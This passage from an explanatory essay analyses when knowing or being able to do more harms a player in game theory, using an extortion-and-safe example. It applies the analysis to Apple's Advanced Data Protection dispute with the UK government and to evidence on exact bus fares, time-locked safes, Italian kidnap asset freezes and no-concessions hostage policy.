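If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, R gives the leader 1 more than L whatever the follower does. The follower therefore also plays R, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader can play L, because the follower's best response to L is L. The leader gets 5 and the follower gets 2. The follower would like to ignore what she sees, but once the leader has played L, ignoring it would lower her payoff by another 1.

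Bertschinger and colleagues then add noise to what the follower sees and examine small changes to that noise. In one equilibrium of the noisy game, some of these changes reduce how much information the channel to the follower can carry and leave both players better off. Such a change can exist only if the players' interests partly coincide. Bertschinger and colleagues note that this condition fails in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's equal loss.

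### Why knowing more never hurts in a pure conflict

Lehrer and Rosenberg state that more information can never harm a player in a two-player zero-sum game. Seeman proves a matching result about ability. If one player's payoffs in a two-player constant-sum game change so that no outcome is worse for her, she does at least as well in equilibrium as before, however the other player's payoffs change. This covers new abilities, because being unable to do something is equivalent to being able to do it only with an enormous loss of payoff.

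Let s be the strategy she plays in an equilibrium of the original game, and v her payoff. In a constant-sum game, her opponent maximizes his own payoff by minimizing hers, so v is the least she can get by playing s. Every outcome in the improved game is at least as good for her as before, so s still guarantees her at least v. In any equilibrium of that game, she plays her best strategy against his. This is at least as good for her as s, so she gets at least v.

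Information works the same way, because a player can always ignore what she has learned. In a pure conflict, ignoring it still guarantees her v, even if her opponent knows what she knows, tries to hurt her as much as he can, and doesn't believe she will ignore it. She has no such guarantee in the guessing game. Declining brought her 3 because the attacker preferred R, and if he stops preferring it, declining brings her 1.

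Mattsson and colleagues illustrate the gain with a treasure hunt. Two players each search one of two places. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1, and they split it if both find it. With no information, each expects one half. If only the defender knows where it is, she always finds it and has to share half the time, so she expects three quarters, even if her rival knows that she knows. But the result guarantees only that her own learning won't hurt her. If the adviser tells both players, her rival's learning lowers her expected payoff from three quarters to one half.

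Lehrer and Rosenberg extend the result to games that two players repeat many times, where a player who uses her information also reveals some of it because her opponent watches her moves. They prove that one source of information is still better for her than another in every such game exactly when it is more informative, meaning that adding noise to it could reproduce the other. She can act on her information less when using it fully would reveal too much.

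Unlike a constant-sum game, extortion can leave both people worse off. When the keeper pays, 100 changes hands and nothing is lost. When the extortionist carries out his threat, she loses 300 and he loses 50, for a total loss of 350. Because both want to avoid this, the threat is useful to him and her inability to open the safe is useful to her. If he instead gained 300 from hurting her, as he would in a constant-sum game, he would hurt her whether or not she could open the safe, and not knowing the combination would save her nothing. Strategic ignorance between two people therefore requires that they share some interest, even though their other interests conflict.

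Information hurts its owner only if the players' interests also differ. If two people want exactly the same thing and can coordinate on getting it, each is glad for the other to know more. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) notes that Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir worked out in 2003, for a class of games, when information benefits the players as a group.

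A small shared interest can be enough for lower costs to hurt a player. Seeman describes a game in which two players always divide 6 between them, but one pays 1.5 to use one of his two moves and the other pays 3.5 to use one of hers. Their only shared interest is in avoiding these costs. Each chooses between the two moves with equal probability, and the first player gets 2.5 on average. If his costly move becomes free, he uses it every time. She can then always choose her best reply to it, which leaves him with 2. Seeman proves that if only one player's costs vary, lowering them can't hurt that player.

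The guarantee is also limited to two-player games. If the guessing game includes a bystander who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two gain in total, the three payoffs always add up to zero, but the defender is still worse off for having an adviser.

### From information to ability

Seeman asked whether a faster computer could leave its owner worse off. In his main example, two players are given the same large number. A player who finds its prime factors gets 1. If only one player does, the other gets 3. If neither does, both lose 10.

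| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 does not | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

This is the game of chicken again. Suppose that player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't do the job and player 2 has a quantum computer that can. In the only equilibrium, player 2 factors the number and player 1 gets 3 for doing nothing. If somebody gives player 1 a quantum computer, there are three equilibria. He gets 3 in one, does the work and gets 1 in another, and in the third each player factors with probability 11/13 and expects 1. Seeman concludes that player 1 would refuse the computer as a gift. It can't raise his payoff above 3 and may lower it, so he has no reason to accept it as long as player 2 can see him refuse.

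Some losses of this kind don't depend on which equilibrium the players reach. In another of Seeman's games, a player has one move that is best for him whatever his opponent does, and her reply to it gives him 3. A subsidy of 2 on his other move makes that move best instead, whatever she does. Her reply changes, and he ends up with 0, including the subsidy. Each version of the game has only one equilibrium, so the subsidy certainly hurts him.

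Seeman also uses the idea to explain free riding. Two students share the credit for ten questions but can't exchange work before the deadline. Each question takes the stronger student 0.1 units of effort. The first seven each take the weaker student the same, but each one after that takes her 1.1, which is more than a question is worth. The stronger student would rather answer all ten than have only seven done, so he answers them all and the weaker student gets 10 without doing any work. If she became as quick as he is, there would also be an equilibrium in which she did all the work and got 9. Seeman takes this as a reason for weak students not to improve, but it applies only within this one assignment, since she might need the skill elsewhere.

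*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a game repeated many times between a player who can reason without limit and one who can follow only the strategies of a finite automaton. This is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, which moves between them in response to its opponent's play. The paper assumes that the machine can always get from any state to any other, so it can't punish its opponent forever. The unlimited player can therefore experiment safely, and has a strategy that is best against every such machine.

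The weaker player can take advantage of this, a result Gilboa and Samet call "the tyranny of the weak". Imagine the factoring game repeated every day against a machine that never factors. Once the unlimited player learns that nothing will change the machine's behavior, he factors every day, since he gets 1 by factoring and loses 10 otherwise. The machine gets 3. They write that the weaker player can "blackmail" the stronger one in some games. This can't happen in a repeated zero-sum game, because the unlimited player has a strategy that holds the machine in the long run to its security level, the most it could guarantee itself against any opponent.

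### Which equilibrium to compare

When a game has several equilibria, most of these results depend on which ones are compared. In the factoring game, Seeman compares player 1's worst equilibrium with the quantum computer to his worst without it, so the computer lowers his payoff by 2. If everyone still expected player 2 to do the work, player 1's payoff would not fall.

The guessing game has the same problem when the tip is moderately reliable. Suppose the adviser is right 92 per cent of the time. In one equilibrium the defender declines and the attacker plays R, which gives her 3. In another she guesses and he plays L, which gives her 1.04. So a tip of this quality may lower her payoff by almost 2 or not at all, depending on what each player expects of the other.

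Bertschinger and colleagues call the choice of which equilibria to compare arbitrary. They instead start from the equilibrium that people are actually in and follow it as the information changes a little at a time. Whether less information can help still depends on the equilibrium. In the leader and follower game, the equilibrium that most favours the leader allows changes that reduce the channel's capacity and benefit both players, but a neighbouring equilibrium allows no such change.

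The keeper's example is ambiguous in the same way. Under the definition of equilibrium given earlier, one equilibrium is for the keeper who knows the combination to plan to refuse every demand and for the extortionist to leave her alone. He would lose 50 by binding himself to a threat against someone who would refuse, and she loses nothing by her plan because he never tests it. In that equilibrium, she gains nothing from not knowing the combination. Solving the game backwards rules out this equilibrium, because she would drop the plan once he had bound himself. Bertschinger and colleagues observe that the ambiguity also disappears from their example of two manufacturers if one accepts only equilibria that pass this test. The keeper's ignorance therefore saves her 100 only if the extortionist would have expected her to give in had she known the combination.

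## Why the ignorance must be visible, early and hard to undo

The keeper's saving of 100 also depends on the extortionist knowing that she can't open the safe, knowing it before he decides whether to threaten her, and having no way to make her able to open it. If any of these conditions fails, she may do worse than if she had known the combination all along.

### When the extortionist misses or doubts the inability

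Let s be the chance that an extortionist who comes to the shop overlooks or disbelieves the keeper's inability and carries out the harm. Not knowing the combination then costs her 300s on average, while knowing it would cost her the 100 she would hand over. She therefore gains from her ignorance only if s is below one third. If s is one fifth, ignorance costs her 60 on average, 40 less than paying. If s is one half, it costs her 150, and she would be better off able to pay.

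The limit gets stricter as the harm gets worse. If the extortionist could do 1,000 of damage over the same 100, s would have to be under one tenth, and for damage of 10,000 it would have to be under one hundredth. If one extortionist in twenty ignored the sign, it would still be worth putting up against a threat of 1,000 or less, but not against a threat of 10,000.

Ignorance that nobody else knows about can't protect someone from an extortionist, because he behaves as he would have anyway. For the same reason, secret knowledge can't hurt its owner. Slantchev's (2014) university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviets build a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if an atomic bomb explodes on their territory. It removes their choice about whether to retaliate, which ought to deter any attack, but they haven't told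 the Americans about it.

Telling the other side may not be enough. In another of Slantchev's examples, a president says he would love to sign a treaty but Congress would never ratify it. A leader who is used to totalitarian government may not believe that a legislature can stop a president. He then holds out for terms that Congress will reject, and both leaders lose a treaty they wanted.

If an extortionist can't tell whether a keeper knows the combination, but thinks the probability that she does is k, a binding threat brings him 100k − 50(1 − k) on average. This is positive whenever k is above one third, so he will threaten even someone who probably can't pay. Suppose four in ten of a shop's staff know the combination and outsiders can't tell which four. He does best to threaten whomever he finds, and those who know lose 100 while those who don't lose 300. If the shop tells only two in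 ten, he does best to leave them all alone, and the two who know are as safe as the other eight. A clerk's safety here depends on the extortionist's opinion of the staff in general, and her own ignorance makes things worse for her if that opinion leads him to threaten her.

The worst case is when someone is hurt for a secret they don't have. Suppose a kidnapper is 80 per cent sure that his prisoner knows where some money is. She says that she doesn't, but someone who knew would say the same. He hurts her, believing that someone who knew would give in to each round half the time. When she still has no answer, his confidence falls to two thirds after one round, one half after two and one third after three. If the answer is worth 100 to him and each round costs him 20, a fourth round would bring him less than 17 on average, so he stops. He needed no commitment device, because each of the three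 rounds was worth its cost to him when he began it. A prisoner who knew could have stopped him at any point by talking, but one who doesn't know can only invent an answer, which gains her no more time than he needs to check it.

It is hard to prove that one doesn't know something. Schelling notes that a person can prove the state of his health through a reputable doctor, and his income with books audited by a reputable firm or, better, with a tax return, since the law punishes fraud. A keeper can prove that she knows the combination by opening the safe, but failing to open it proves very little. This is another reason to prefer a time lock to an ignorant clerk, since an extortionist can see a timer but can't check what the clerk knows.

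Her reputation also matters. Schelling writes that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a man who really is obstinate. In his example, a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets 10 dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, a new clerk who says she can't open the safe is more believable than a locksmith who says the same, so s tends to be higher for someone known for finding things out.

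### When the inability comes too late

An extortionist who has already committed himself to a threat can't back down when he learns that his target is unable to pay. In the example, the result depends on whether he made his bet with the accomplice before or after the keeper lost the ability to open the safe.

| Order of events | Keeper | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| She visibly loses the ability to pay, then he decides whether to bet | 0 | 0 |
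| He bets while she can pay, and she remains able to | −100 | +100 |
| He bets while she can pay, and she then loses the ability | −300 | −50 |

A keeper who knew about the bet wouldn't choose to forget the combination, because paying would cost her less. But she could lose the ability to pay by accident, for instance if the timer locks the safe for the night or the colleague with the second signature goes home. Both she and the extortionist would then regret the bet.

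Schelling says that a target must show disbelief or obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, and that showing it just before he acts is too late. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the threatener can no longer withdraw the threat. The same timing matters for a target who binds herself to refuse. If she does so before he commits himself, he can't influence her, and a threat would only make the harm certain. If she does so after he has committed himself, she makes the harm certain herself.

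A deal is also likely to fail when both sides bind themselves at about the same time. Suppose the house buyer swears to pay no more than 16,000 dollars just as the seller swears to take no less than 19,000, and both must keep their oaths. The house is worth 20,000 to the buyer, so a sale at 19,000 would have suited them both, but the two oaths together rule out every price.

An example from Slantchev can show how much this matters in a crisis. Two countries each decide whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5. In the equilibrium he considers reasonable for such a crisis, each escalates one time in five, so the chance of disaster is 1 in 25, and each has an expected payoff of −0.2. If only one country can visibly make itself unable to back down, it does so and gets 1, because the other gives way.

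Suppose that both countries can burn their bridges and must choose at the same time. With the same figures, in one equilibrium each does so with probability 3/13. The chance of disaster rises to 1 in 13, and each country expects about −0.38, so both would prefer that neither had the option. In other equilibria, only one country burns its bridges, but the two must somehow agree on which one.

Schelling calls one way out of some stalemates casuistry. One side shows his opponent that the opponent isn't committed, or makes the terms of the commitment so unclear that the people watching can't tell whether the opponent has kept it. The extortionist bet his accomplice 60 that he would harm anyone who *refused* him. A keeper who can't open the safe might quickly point out that she hasn't refused anything. If the accomplice accepts this, the extortionist can leave without paying the 60, which he would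 prefer, since harming her would cost him 50.

### When the keeper can get the knowledge back

Suppose the keeper doesn't know the combination but could get it by phoning the owner or searching the office. Let r be what she would lose by getting it under threat. She would lose r + 100 by finding the combination and paying, and 300 by refusing, so her ignorance protects her only if r is above 200.

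| Cost of regaining the combination (r) | What she would do under a binding threat | What the extortionist does | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pay | Threatens her | 100 |
| 20 | Find the combination and pay | Threatens her | 120 |
| 150 | Find the combination and pay | Threatens her | 250 |
| 250 | Refuse | Leaves her alone | 0 |

With r at 20, the extortionist threatens her anyway, and she loses 120, which is 20 more than if she had known the combination. Until r reaches 200, raising it only adds to her loss and doesn't deter the extortionist, because he still gets his 100 and she pays for the search. A shop that only partly hides the combination from its staff may therefore do them more harm than one that tells everybody.

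The extortionist also has to know roughly what r is. If r is 250 and he thinks it is 20, he will commit himself to a threat, she will refuse his demand because she would rather refuse it than meet it, and she will lose 300. How high r must be to protect her depends on the harm he can do. If he could do 400 of damage instead of 300, r would have to be above 300.

Delay can protect her even when the knowledge is easy to regain. Slantchev explains that a threat meant to make someone do something needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off complying forever. But a deadline is useless if she can't meet it. Suppose the extortionist counts each minute of waiting in the shop as a loss of 5, because it adds to his risk of arrest. If the owner can arrive with the combination in ten minutes, he loses 50 by waiting and still comes out 50 ahead. If she needs half an hour, he loses 150 and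 does better to stay away. An extortionist who can threaten by phone from another country may be able to wait for weeks, and a half-hour delay won't deter him.

Someone else may also be able to undo the inability. Schelling points out this weakness in the house buyer's bet. The third party collects the 5,000 dollars only if the buyer pays more than 16,000, which the buyer doesn't intend to do. So the seller can offer the third party a modest sum, say 100 dollars, to release the buyer, warning that he will otherwise sell at 16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The third party does better to take the money. The buyer can then pay up to 20,000 again, and the bargaining starts over.

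The keeper who protects herself with a forfeit of 250 has the same problem. Once she faces a binding threat, the person holding the forfeit expects her to refuse, which would bring him nothing, so he would accept a small payment to release her. She would agree to any price below 200. If he asks for 20, she loses 120, the same as if she had looked for the combination at a cost of 20, so the price of release plays the same role as r.

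This weakness can also help her, because the extortionist's bet is just as easy to cancel. If she refuses, he can harm her at a cost of 50, which gets his accomplice nothing, or pay the accomplice 25 to call off the bet, which leaves both men better off. A keeper who foresees this will refuse, so his threat works only if the accomplice is out of reach or known never to bargain. Schelling notes that a third party who is expensive to reach makes such a commitment real up to the cost of reaching him, and that bets with many people are harder to cancel than a bet with one. He also imagines institutions that specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

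### When an adversary can forbid the inability: Apple and the UK government

Strong encryption can make r enormous, at least while the mathematics behind it holds. The US National Security Agency has warned that recent discoveries by AI companies threaten it, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Apple offers a setting called Advanced Data Protection (ADP) for iCloud, its online storage service. Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that ADP generates and stores the encryption keys on users' devices. Apple never holds the keys, so it can't read the accounts even when it receives a lawful request. Without ADP, Apple keeps the keys to backups, photos and notes and can hand over the contents.

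A company in this position resembles a keeper who has never known the combination. But a government, unlike the extortionist in the shop, can order the company to stay able to comply. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The government is not an extortionist in the sense used here, since it claims a legal right to what it asks for. Its spokesperson told Martin that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home or parcels, and that the powers come with strict safeguards. The dispute is still a good test of inability as a defence, because how the defence works doesn't depend on who is in the right.

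Both sides prepared for the conflict. The EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that Apple's 2023 filings to the British government raised the possibility of disabling features such as ADP instead of giving access. Parliament amended the Act in 2024, and the law firm Ashfords says in *Apple removes end to end encryption tool for UK customers* that some providers may now have to notify the government before they change their security measures. Such a rule lets a government object before a company loses the ability to give access, when the change is still easier to stop.

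On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the government had served a notice on Apple. Landau (2025) told a US congressional committee that the reported order covered encrypted iCloud data wherever it was stored. From 21 February, Apple stopped new users in the UK from turning on ADP. Apple wrote on its support page that it had never built a backdoor or master key to its products and never would.

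Apple couldn't withdraw ADP as easily from people in the UK who already used it. Muffett, who blogs about security, quotes Apple as writing that it can't disable the feature automatically for them, and that they will have a period of time to turn it off themselves if they want to keep using their accounts. The inability was thus as hard to undo as its designers had intended, but only for accounts that already had ADP. New accounts could get the same protection only while Apple offered the feature, and it could stop offering it at once. Martin judges that Apple effectively complied with the notice by withdrawing ADP, although the details of the notice are secret.

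Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges, Singh and Johnson, refused on 7 April 2025 (*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2025). Reuters reported that Apple was the company involved (*Apple appealing against UK 'back door' order, tribunal confirms*, 2025).

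The next judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, describes what followed. In July 2025, the Financial Times quoted a British official who said that the Home Office would basically have to back down because the dispute was annoying the US vice-president. On 19 August, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate". On 1 October, the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported days later that the tribunal had dismissed Apple's claim after a "change in circumstances". According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, the new order covered only British users' data. Apple filed a second claim in July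 2026.

If these reports are right, American pressure narrowed the order but didn't end it. Apple still offers ADP everywhere else, so it remains unable to read customers' data where the British government couldn't insist on access or chose not to.

The secrecy affected Apple's bargaining position too. Schelling observes that pledging one's reputation is a powerful way to commit oneself, but only if an audience can see both the position and the outcome. A bargainer whose opponent answers to a public may try to keep that public from seeing the negotiation. Apple's promise never to build a backdoor is a pledge of this kind, and customers can't hold the company to it if the law forbids Apple to tell them about a demand. Whatever the government's reasons for it, the secrecy made a quiet concession easier. Apple withdrew ADP openly, so British customers could see that they had lost the protection.

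The government argued that confirming the notice would damage national security. Its evidence was that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied that any notice existed, and that an investigation had found no official source for the press reports. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the government produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any damage. On 19 November 2026, the tribunal rejected the argument and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind the press reports, and concluded that official confirmation would tell hostile actors little they didn't already know. The judges accepted that publishing the notice's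 full content would be harmful.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of late November 2026, new users in the UK still couldn't turn ADP on. Existing users still had it, and Apple had set no date for them to switch it off. One question for the hearing is whether the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers its customers. If it does, the government can prevent a company from putting customers' data beyond the company's own reach, however well the encryption works.

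## Field evidence from robberies and ransoms

The keeper's example implies that attackers will leave alone people who visibly can't pay, and will carry on where the inability is hidden, comes too late or is easy to get round. Bus companies, shops and governments have all tried to put money beyond the reach of the person under threat. None of them ran a controlled experiment, so the evidence consists of counts of robberies and kidnappings before and after each change. Differences in those counts may also reflect other changes at the time, or attackers going elsewhere.

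### Exact fares on American buses

Bus drivers in the 1960s carried cash to make change, so they could hand it over to a robber at once, like a keeper who knows a safe's combination. Robbery and assault of American drivers rose fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*, a study of possible countermeasures. In May 1968 a robber shot a driver in Washington, D.C., and eight days later another driver was murdered. By the middle of the year, Washington had a fare system in which drivers didn't need to give change in cash. Many other cities copied it over the following year, and New York's buses began requiring the exact fare in August 1969.

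*The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, 1974), a RAND study of robbery on New York's transport system, shows that reported bus robberies rose from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the city introduced exact fares. There were 7 or fewer in every month afterwards. The study also cites a Stanford Research Institute finding that monthly robberies fell by an average of 98 per cent in 15 cities after they adopted exact-fare plans.

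These figures overstate the effect of the fare changes, because cities made them in response to a surge in robberies, and surges tend to subside. The Stanford comparison also covered only one to six months before each change and four to nine months after. Still, a surge subsiding by itself would be unlikely to shrink by nine tenths as soon as New York's rule took effect, or to shrink as sharply in 15 cities.

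Buses also suited the method unusually well. The rule covered every bus in a city, so a robber didn't have to guess which drivers could pay. Fares went into a safe, and a driver who gave no change had little else to hand over. In a shop with a locked safe, a robber can still demand the cash in the till.

### Where the bus robbers went

Criminologists call it displacement when an obstacle moves crime instead of preventing it. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) distinguishes a change of target, a change of method and a switch to another type of crime. In New York, the subway booths where clerks sold tokens were an obvious new target because they were full of cash. Subway robberies grew by 46 per cent a year before the exact-fare rule and by 92 per cent a year after it. Police officers who questioned arrested robbers were sure that the men had moved from other targets. A transit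 patrolman told the New York Times that the people who used to hold up buses and taxis "now knock off change booths".

Chaiken and colleagues fitted a trend to the years before and after the surge in bus robberies, and found that subway robberies had grown by about 56 per cent a year in both periods. During the surge, subway robberies were below this trend, but bus and subway robberies together were above it. The most likely explanation is that some robbers moved from the subway to buses while drivers were easy targets, and returned when drivers no longer were. Other bus robbers had not come from the subway, and the subway figures show no sign that they moved there afterwards.

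Some of that second group may have turned to taxis. Taxi robberies rose in the three months after the change, but Chaiken and colleagues call the evidence for a link marginal at best. They suspect that at least some of the crime that seems to disappear after a measure like this moves to targets nobody thought to check. They also describe a multiplier effect, in which a few people show that a crime is safe and profitable and others quickly take it up. An obstacle can make people give it up just as quickly, so the initial drop can overstate the obstacle's lasting effect.

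A robber who moves from a driver with a locked box to a clerk with an open drawer is making the comparison that the keeper's example predicts, so displacement is not evidence against the idea that being unable to comply protects a person. But the clerk is robbed instead. Token-booth robbers were commonly armed and took about 150 dollars on average, while those who robbed passengers took about 50. Chaiken and colleagues quote Danzig, who looked at displacement from an economist's point of view and observed that an administrator in charge of buses, taxis and subways together might never have agreed to exact fares.

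### Time locks in Australian betting shops

Shops give a harder test because they can't lock everything away. *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) examines the state agency that ran off-track betting in Victoria. The agency had 425 outlets in 1979 and 432 in 1988. In late 1980 it gave selling staff cash boxes with time locks, and in late 1981 it limited the cash at each selling position to 500 Australian dollars. In late 1987 it put adjustable time locks on the main safes. The measures covered all but the safest country offices, and notices at the entrances advertised them.

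Clarke and McGrath compared police counts of armed robberies at the betting shops with those at banks and at commercial premises in general. The table gives the averages of their yearly figures before and after the first measure.

| Armed robberies a year in Victoria | 1979–80 | 1981–86 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting shops | 43.5 | 14.5 | 28 | 14 |
| Banks | 39.5 | 77.8 | 129 | 61 |
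| Commercial premises (firearm robberies only) | 323 | 332.7 | 437 | 262 |

Betting-shop robberies fell by two thirds after the cash boxes arrived, while robberies of commercial premises barely changed and bank robberies almost doubled. The first year, 1981, is the most informative because the shops had time-locked boxes but, for most of the year, no cash limit. Betting-shop robberies dropped from 47 in 1980 to 20 in 1981, while robberies of commercial premises fell by only a fifth.

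The amounts stolen fit less well. If the average haul in 1979 is set at 100, it was already down to 45 in 1980, though the boxes came only at the end of that year. It then stayed below 30 until 1984, when it jumped to 93, and it reached 119 in 1987. Clarke and McGrath don't explain the 1984 jump. Some robbers may have got staff to open the main safes, which had no time locks until the end of 1987. With so few robberies a year, a couple of large hauls could also have changed the average a lot.

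The agency seems to have saved money. Clarke and McGrath estimate that it would have lost about 771,000 dollars from 1981 to 1986 if robberies of its shops had followed the pattern elsewhere and hauls had stayed at their earlier size. It actually lost about 157,000. The boxes cost 360,000 to fit, leaving a net saving of roughly 250,000. They call the calculation crude, and it depends on treating the high losses of 1979 and 1980 as normal.

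It is hard to tell whether the robbers switched to banks. Bank robberies rose by about 38 a year between the first two periods, more than the fall of 29 a year at betting shops. Clarke looked for displacement between banks and other premises in Victoria and found no sign of it, though Australian robbers told interviewers that they would turn to other places if their usual targets became harder to rob.

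Clarke and McGrath cite a 1988 study by Hunter of convenience stores in Florida, some of which had signs saying that the store used a drop safe or time-release safe and that the clerk could reach only limited funds. The Los Angeles police recommend this sort of sign, but the stores that had them were no less likely to be robbed. Stores may have put up signs because they had already had trouble, which would hide a real benefit. Or the robbers may not have cared about the safe because they had come for whatever was in the till.

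7-Eleven's experience supports the second explanation. The chain pressed its American stores to keep less cash within reach, and the average loss per robbery halved between 1975 and 1980, to under 100 dollars. Most of the robbers researchers interviewed said a robbery wasn't worth the risk for less than that. So a time lock may protect a clerk only if she also has very little cash to hand over. The Victorian agency took both measures, and the bus companies did too, in effect. British bookmakers adopted time-delay safes along with low cash limits, electronic door locks and cameras. A trade article on PoliticsHome says their shops have among the lowest levels of crime, but it's unclear which of these measures worked.

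News of a protective measure also takes time to spread. The Victorian shops fitted time locks to their main safes at the end of 1987 and still had 14 robberies in 1988. In the first half of 1989 they had one, in which the robber got five dollars. Clarke and McGrath suggest that criminals needed a year or so to hear about the safes. On the New York subway, Chaiken and colleagues found that robbers were also slow to learn where protection had not increased. In 1965 the city put a police officer on every train and in every station from eight in the evening until four in the morning. Serious crime also fell during the day, when patrols were no heavier than before, and daytime robbers took about eight months to notice. Robbers act on what they believe about their targets, so for months they can avoid unprotected targets or rob protected ones.

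### Italy's freeze on families' money

Schelling imagined a law that would confine a kidnap victim's relatives so that they couldn't pay. Italy's Law 82 of 15 March 1991 instead provided for freezing the assets of kidnap victims and their close families. Before then, individual magistrates had decided whether to freeze them.

Most of the fall in kidnappings for ransom in Italy came before the law. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) combines Interior Ministry data with a published archive of cases and counts 688 kidnappings from 1968 to 2012. Of these, 511 took place between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year. The rate fell to about 10 a year from 1985 to 1994, and after that the crime largely disappeared. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the freeze was not a turning point and explains little by itself. *What is Old is New Again*, an article by the cyber-security company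 Recorded Future, says that the law appeared to work and that legal officials reported a fall in kidnappings, but the longer record makes the law's effect doubtful.

The decline in kidnappings has many other explanations. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia responsible for most of them, was moving into the cocaine trade, which paid better at less risk. Police killed an entire gang of four at Luino before it could carry out a planned abduction. Parliament withdrew prison privileges from kidnappers who refused to cooperate. A handful of families in one part of Calabria had come to dominate the business, which made them easier to track. Barbieri and Mete give the most weight to politics. Television had made the victims' relatives into public figures, and a weak government could no longer risk looking helpless.

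The 1991 law was also far from making payment impossible. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms continued after it passed. Families whose accounts a magistrate had frozen felt betrayed and looked for other ways to pay. Some state bodies had long used informers and intermediaries to buy hostages out, and Barbieri and Mete doubt that the law stopped this. Evidence of payments increased in the 1990s, perhaps because journalists were now watching for covert state funds. A kidnapper who knew this had reason to expect that someone would pay.

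A family that plans to pay secretly also has a reason not to call the police, and unreported cases would make the law look more effective than it was. Barbieri and Mete say that families reported almost all kidnappings because they found the crime so intolerable. But that judgement covers the whole era, and the freeze gave families a new motive for silence. The official count for the 1990s is therefore less reliable than the count for the 1970s. Concealment can't explain the fall in the late 1980s, though, because most families could still pay openly then.

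In one case from before the law, a family lost the ability to pay after the threat had been made. Kidnappers took Cesare Casella, a young man from Pavia, in January 1988 and asked for eight billion lire, then one billion. His family paid the one billion that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' accounts, and later attempts at a second payment failed. The gang, already holding Casella, didn't let him go. On Christmas Eve 1989, police commandos took the place of the ransom courier, shot one of the kidnappers in the foot and captured him. Five weeks later, after 743 days in captivity, Casella freed himself from the stake that held him. His case resembles that of a keeper who loses the ability to pay after the extortionist has committed himself to the threat, though a gang that had already collected a billion lire might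 have held out for more in any case.

The average length of captivity rose from 49 days in the 1970s to 99 in the 1980s, then fell to 74 in the 1990s, the decade of the freeze. About 12 per cent of the victims in the database died. Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, argue that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping rarer but could affect how long captivity lasts and how many hostages die.

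Penalties also affect deaths, so the effect of a freeze is hard to isolate. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, examined Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. They found that deaths became more common after Italy raised the sentence for kidnapping, because this reduced the extra punishment for murder, and that the trend reversed when Italy later raised the sentence for killing a hostage. In the keeper's example, this changes how much the extortionist loses by carrying out the harm. A victim who can't pay depends heavily on that loss, since it may be the kidnapper's only reason to let her live.

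### Governments that refuse to pay

The United States relies on refusing concessions to hostage-takers. In March 1973, gunmen from the Palestinian group Black September seized American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Asked about the demands at a press conference, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard his answer on the news and within hours murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes how this answer to one question became general policy. Jenkins led RAND's early research on hostage-taking and later helped negotiate ransoms for private clients.

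A government that refuses on principle to pay ransom could still pay, so its position resembles that of the keeper who swears she won't open the safe. Jenkins says kidnappers may ignore the policy because they haven't heard of it, don't believe it, or want something else. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of these and probably knew nothing of the policy. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs after cash, carried out 118. Such gangs can also get money from relatives or employers. Washington has generally not interfered with those payments, although at least two families of hostages in Syria were warned that they could face prosecution for trying to pay.

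Disbelief was reasonable, because governments had secretly made concessions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for its help freeing Americans held in Lebanon. The captors released individual hostages as the arms arrived, and took new ones. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2014 New York Times investigation found that most European governments denied paying ransoms while they helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates collect at least 125 million dollars. Secret payments may deceive voters, but the kidnappers who receive them know which government pays.

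Some kidnappers gain even when everyone refuses to pay. They may want publicity, hostages to shield them from bombing, or an excuse to murder a hostage and blame a government for refusing to give in. Being unable to pay gives no protection against them, just as it would not have helped the keeper if the extortionist had gained from hurting her.

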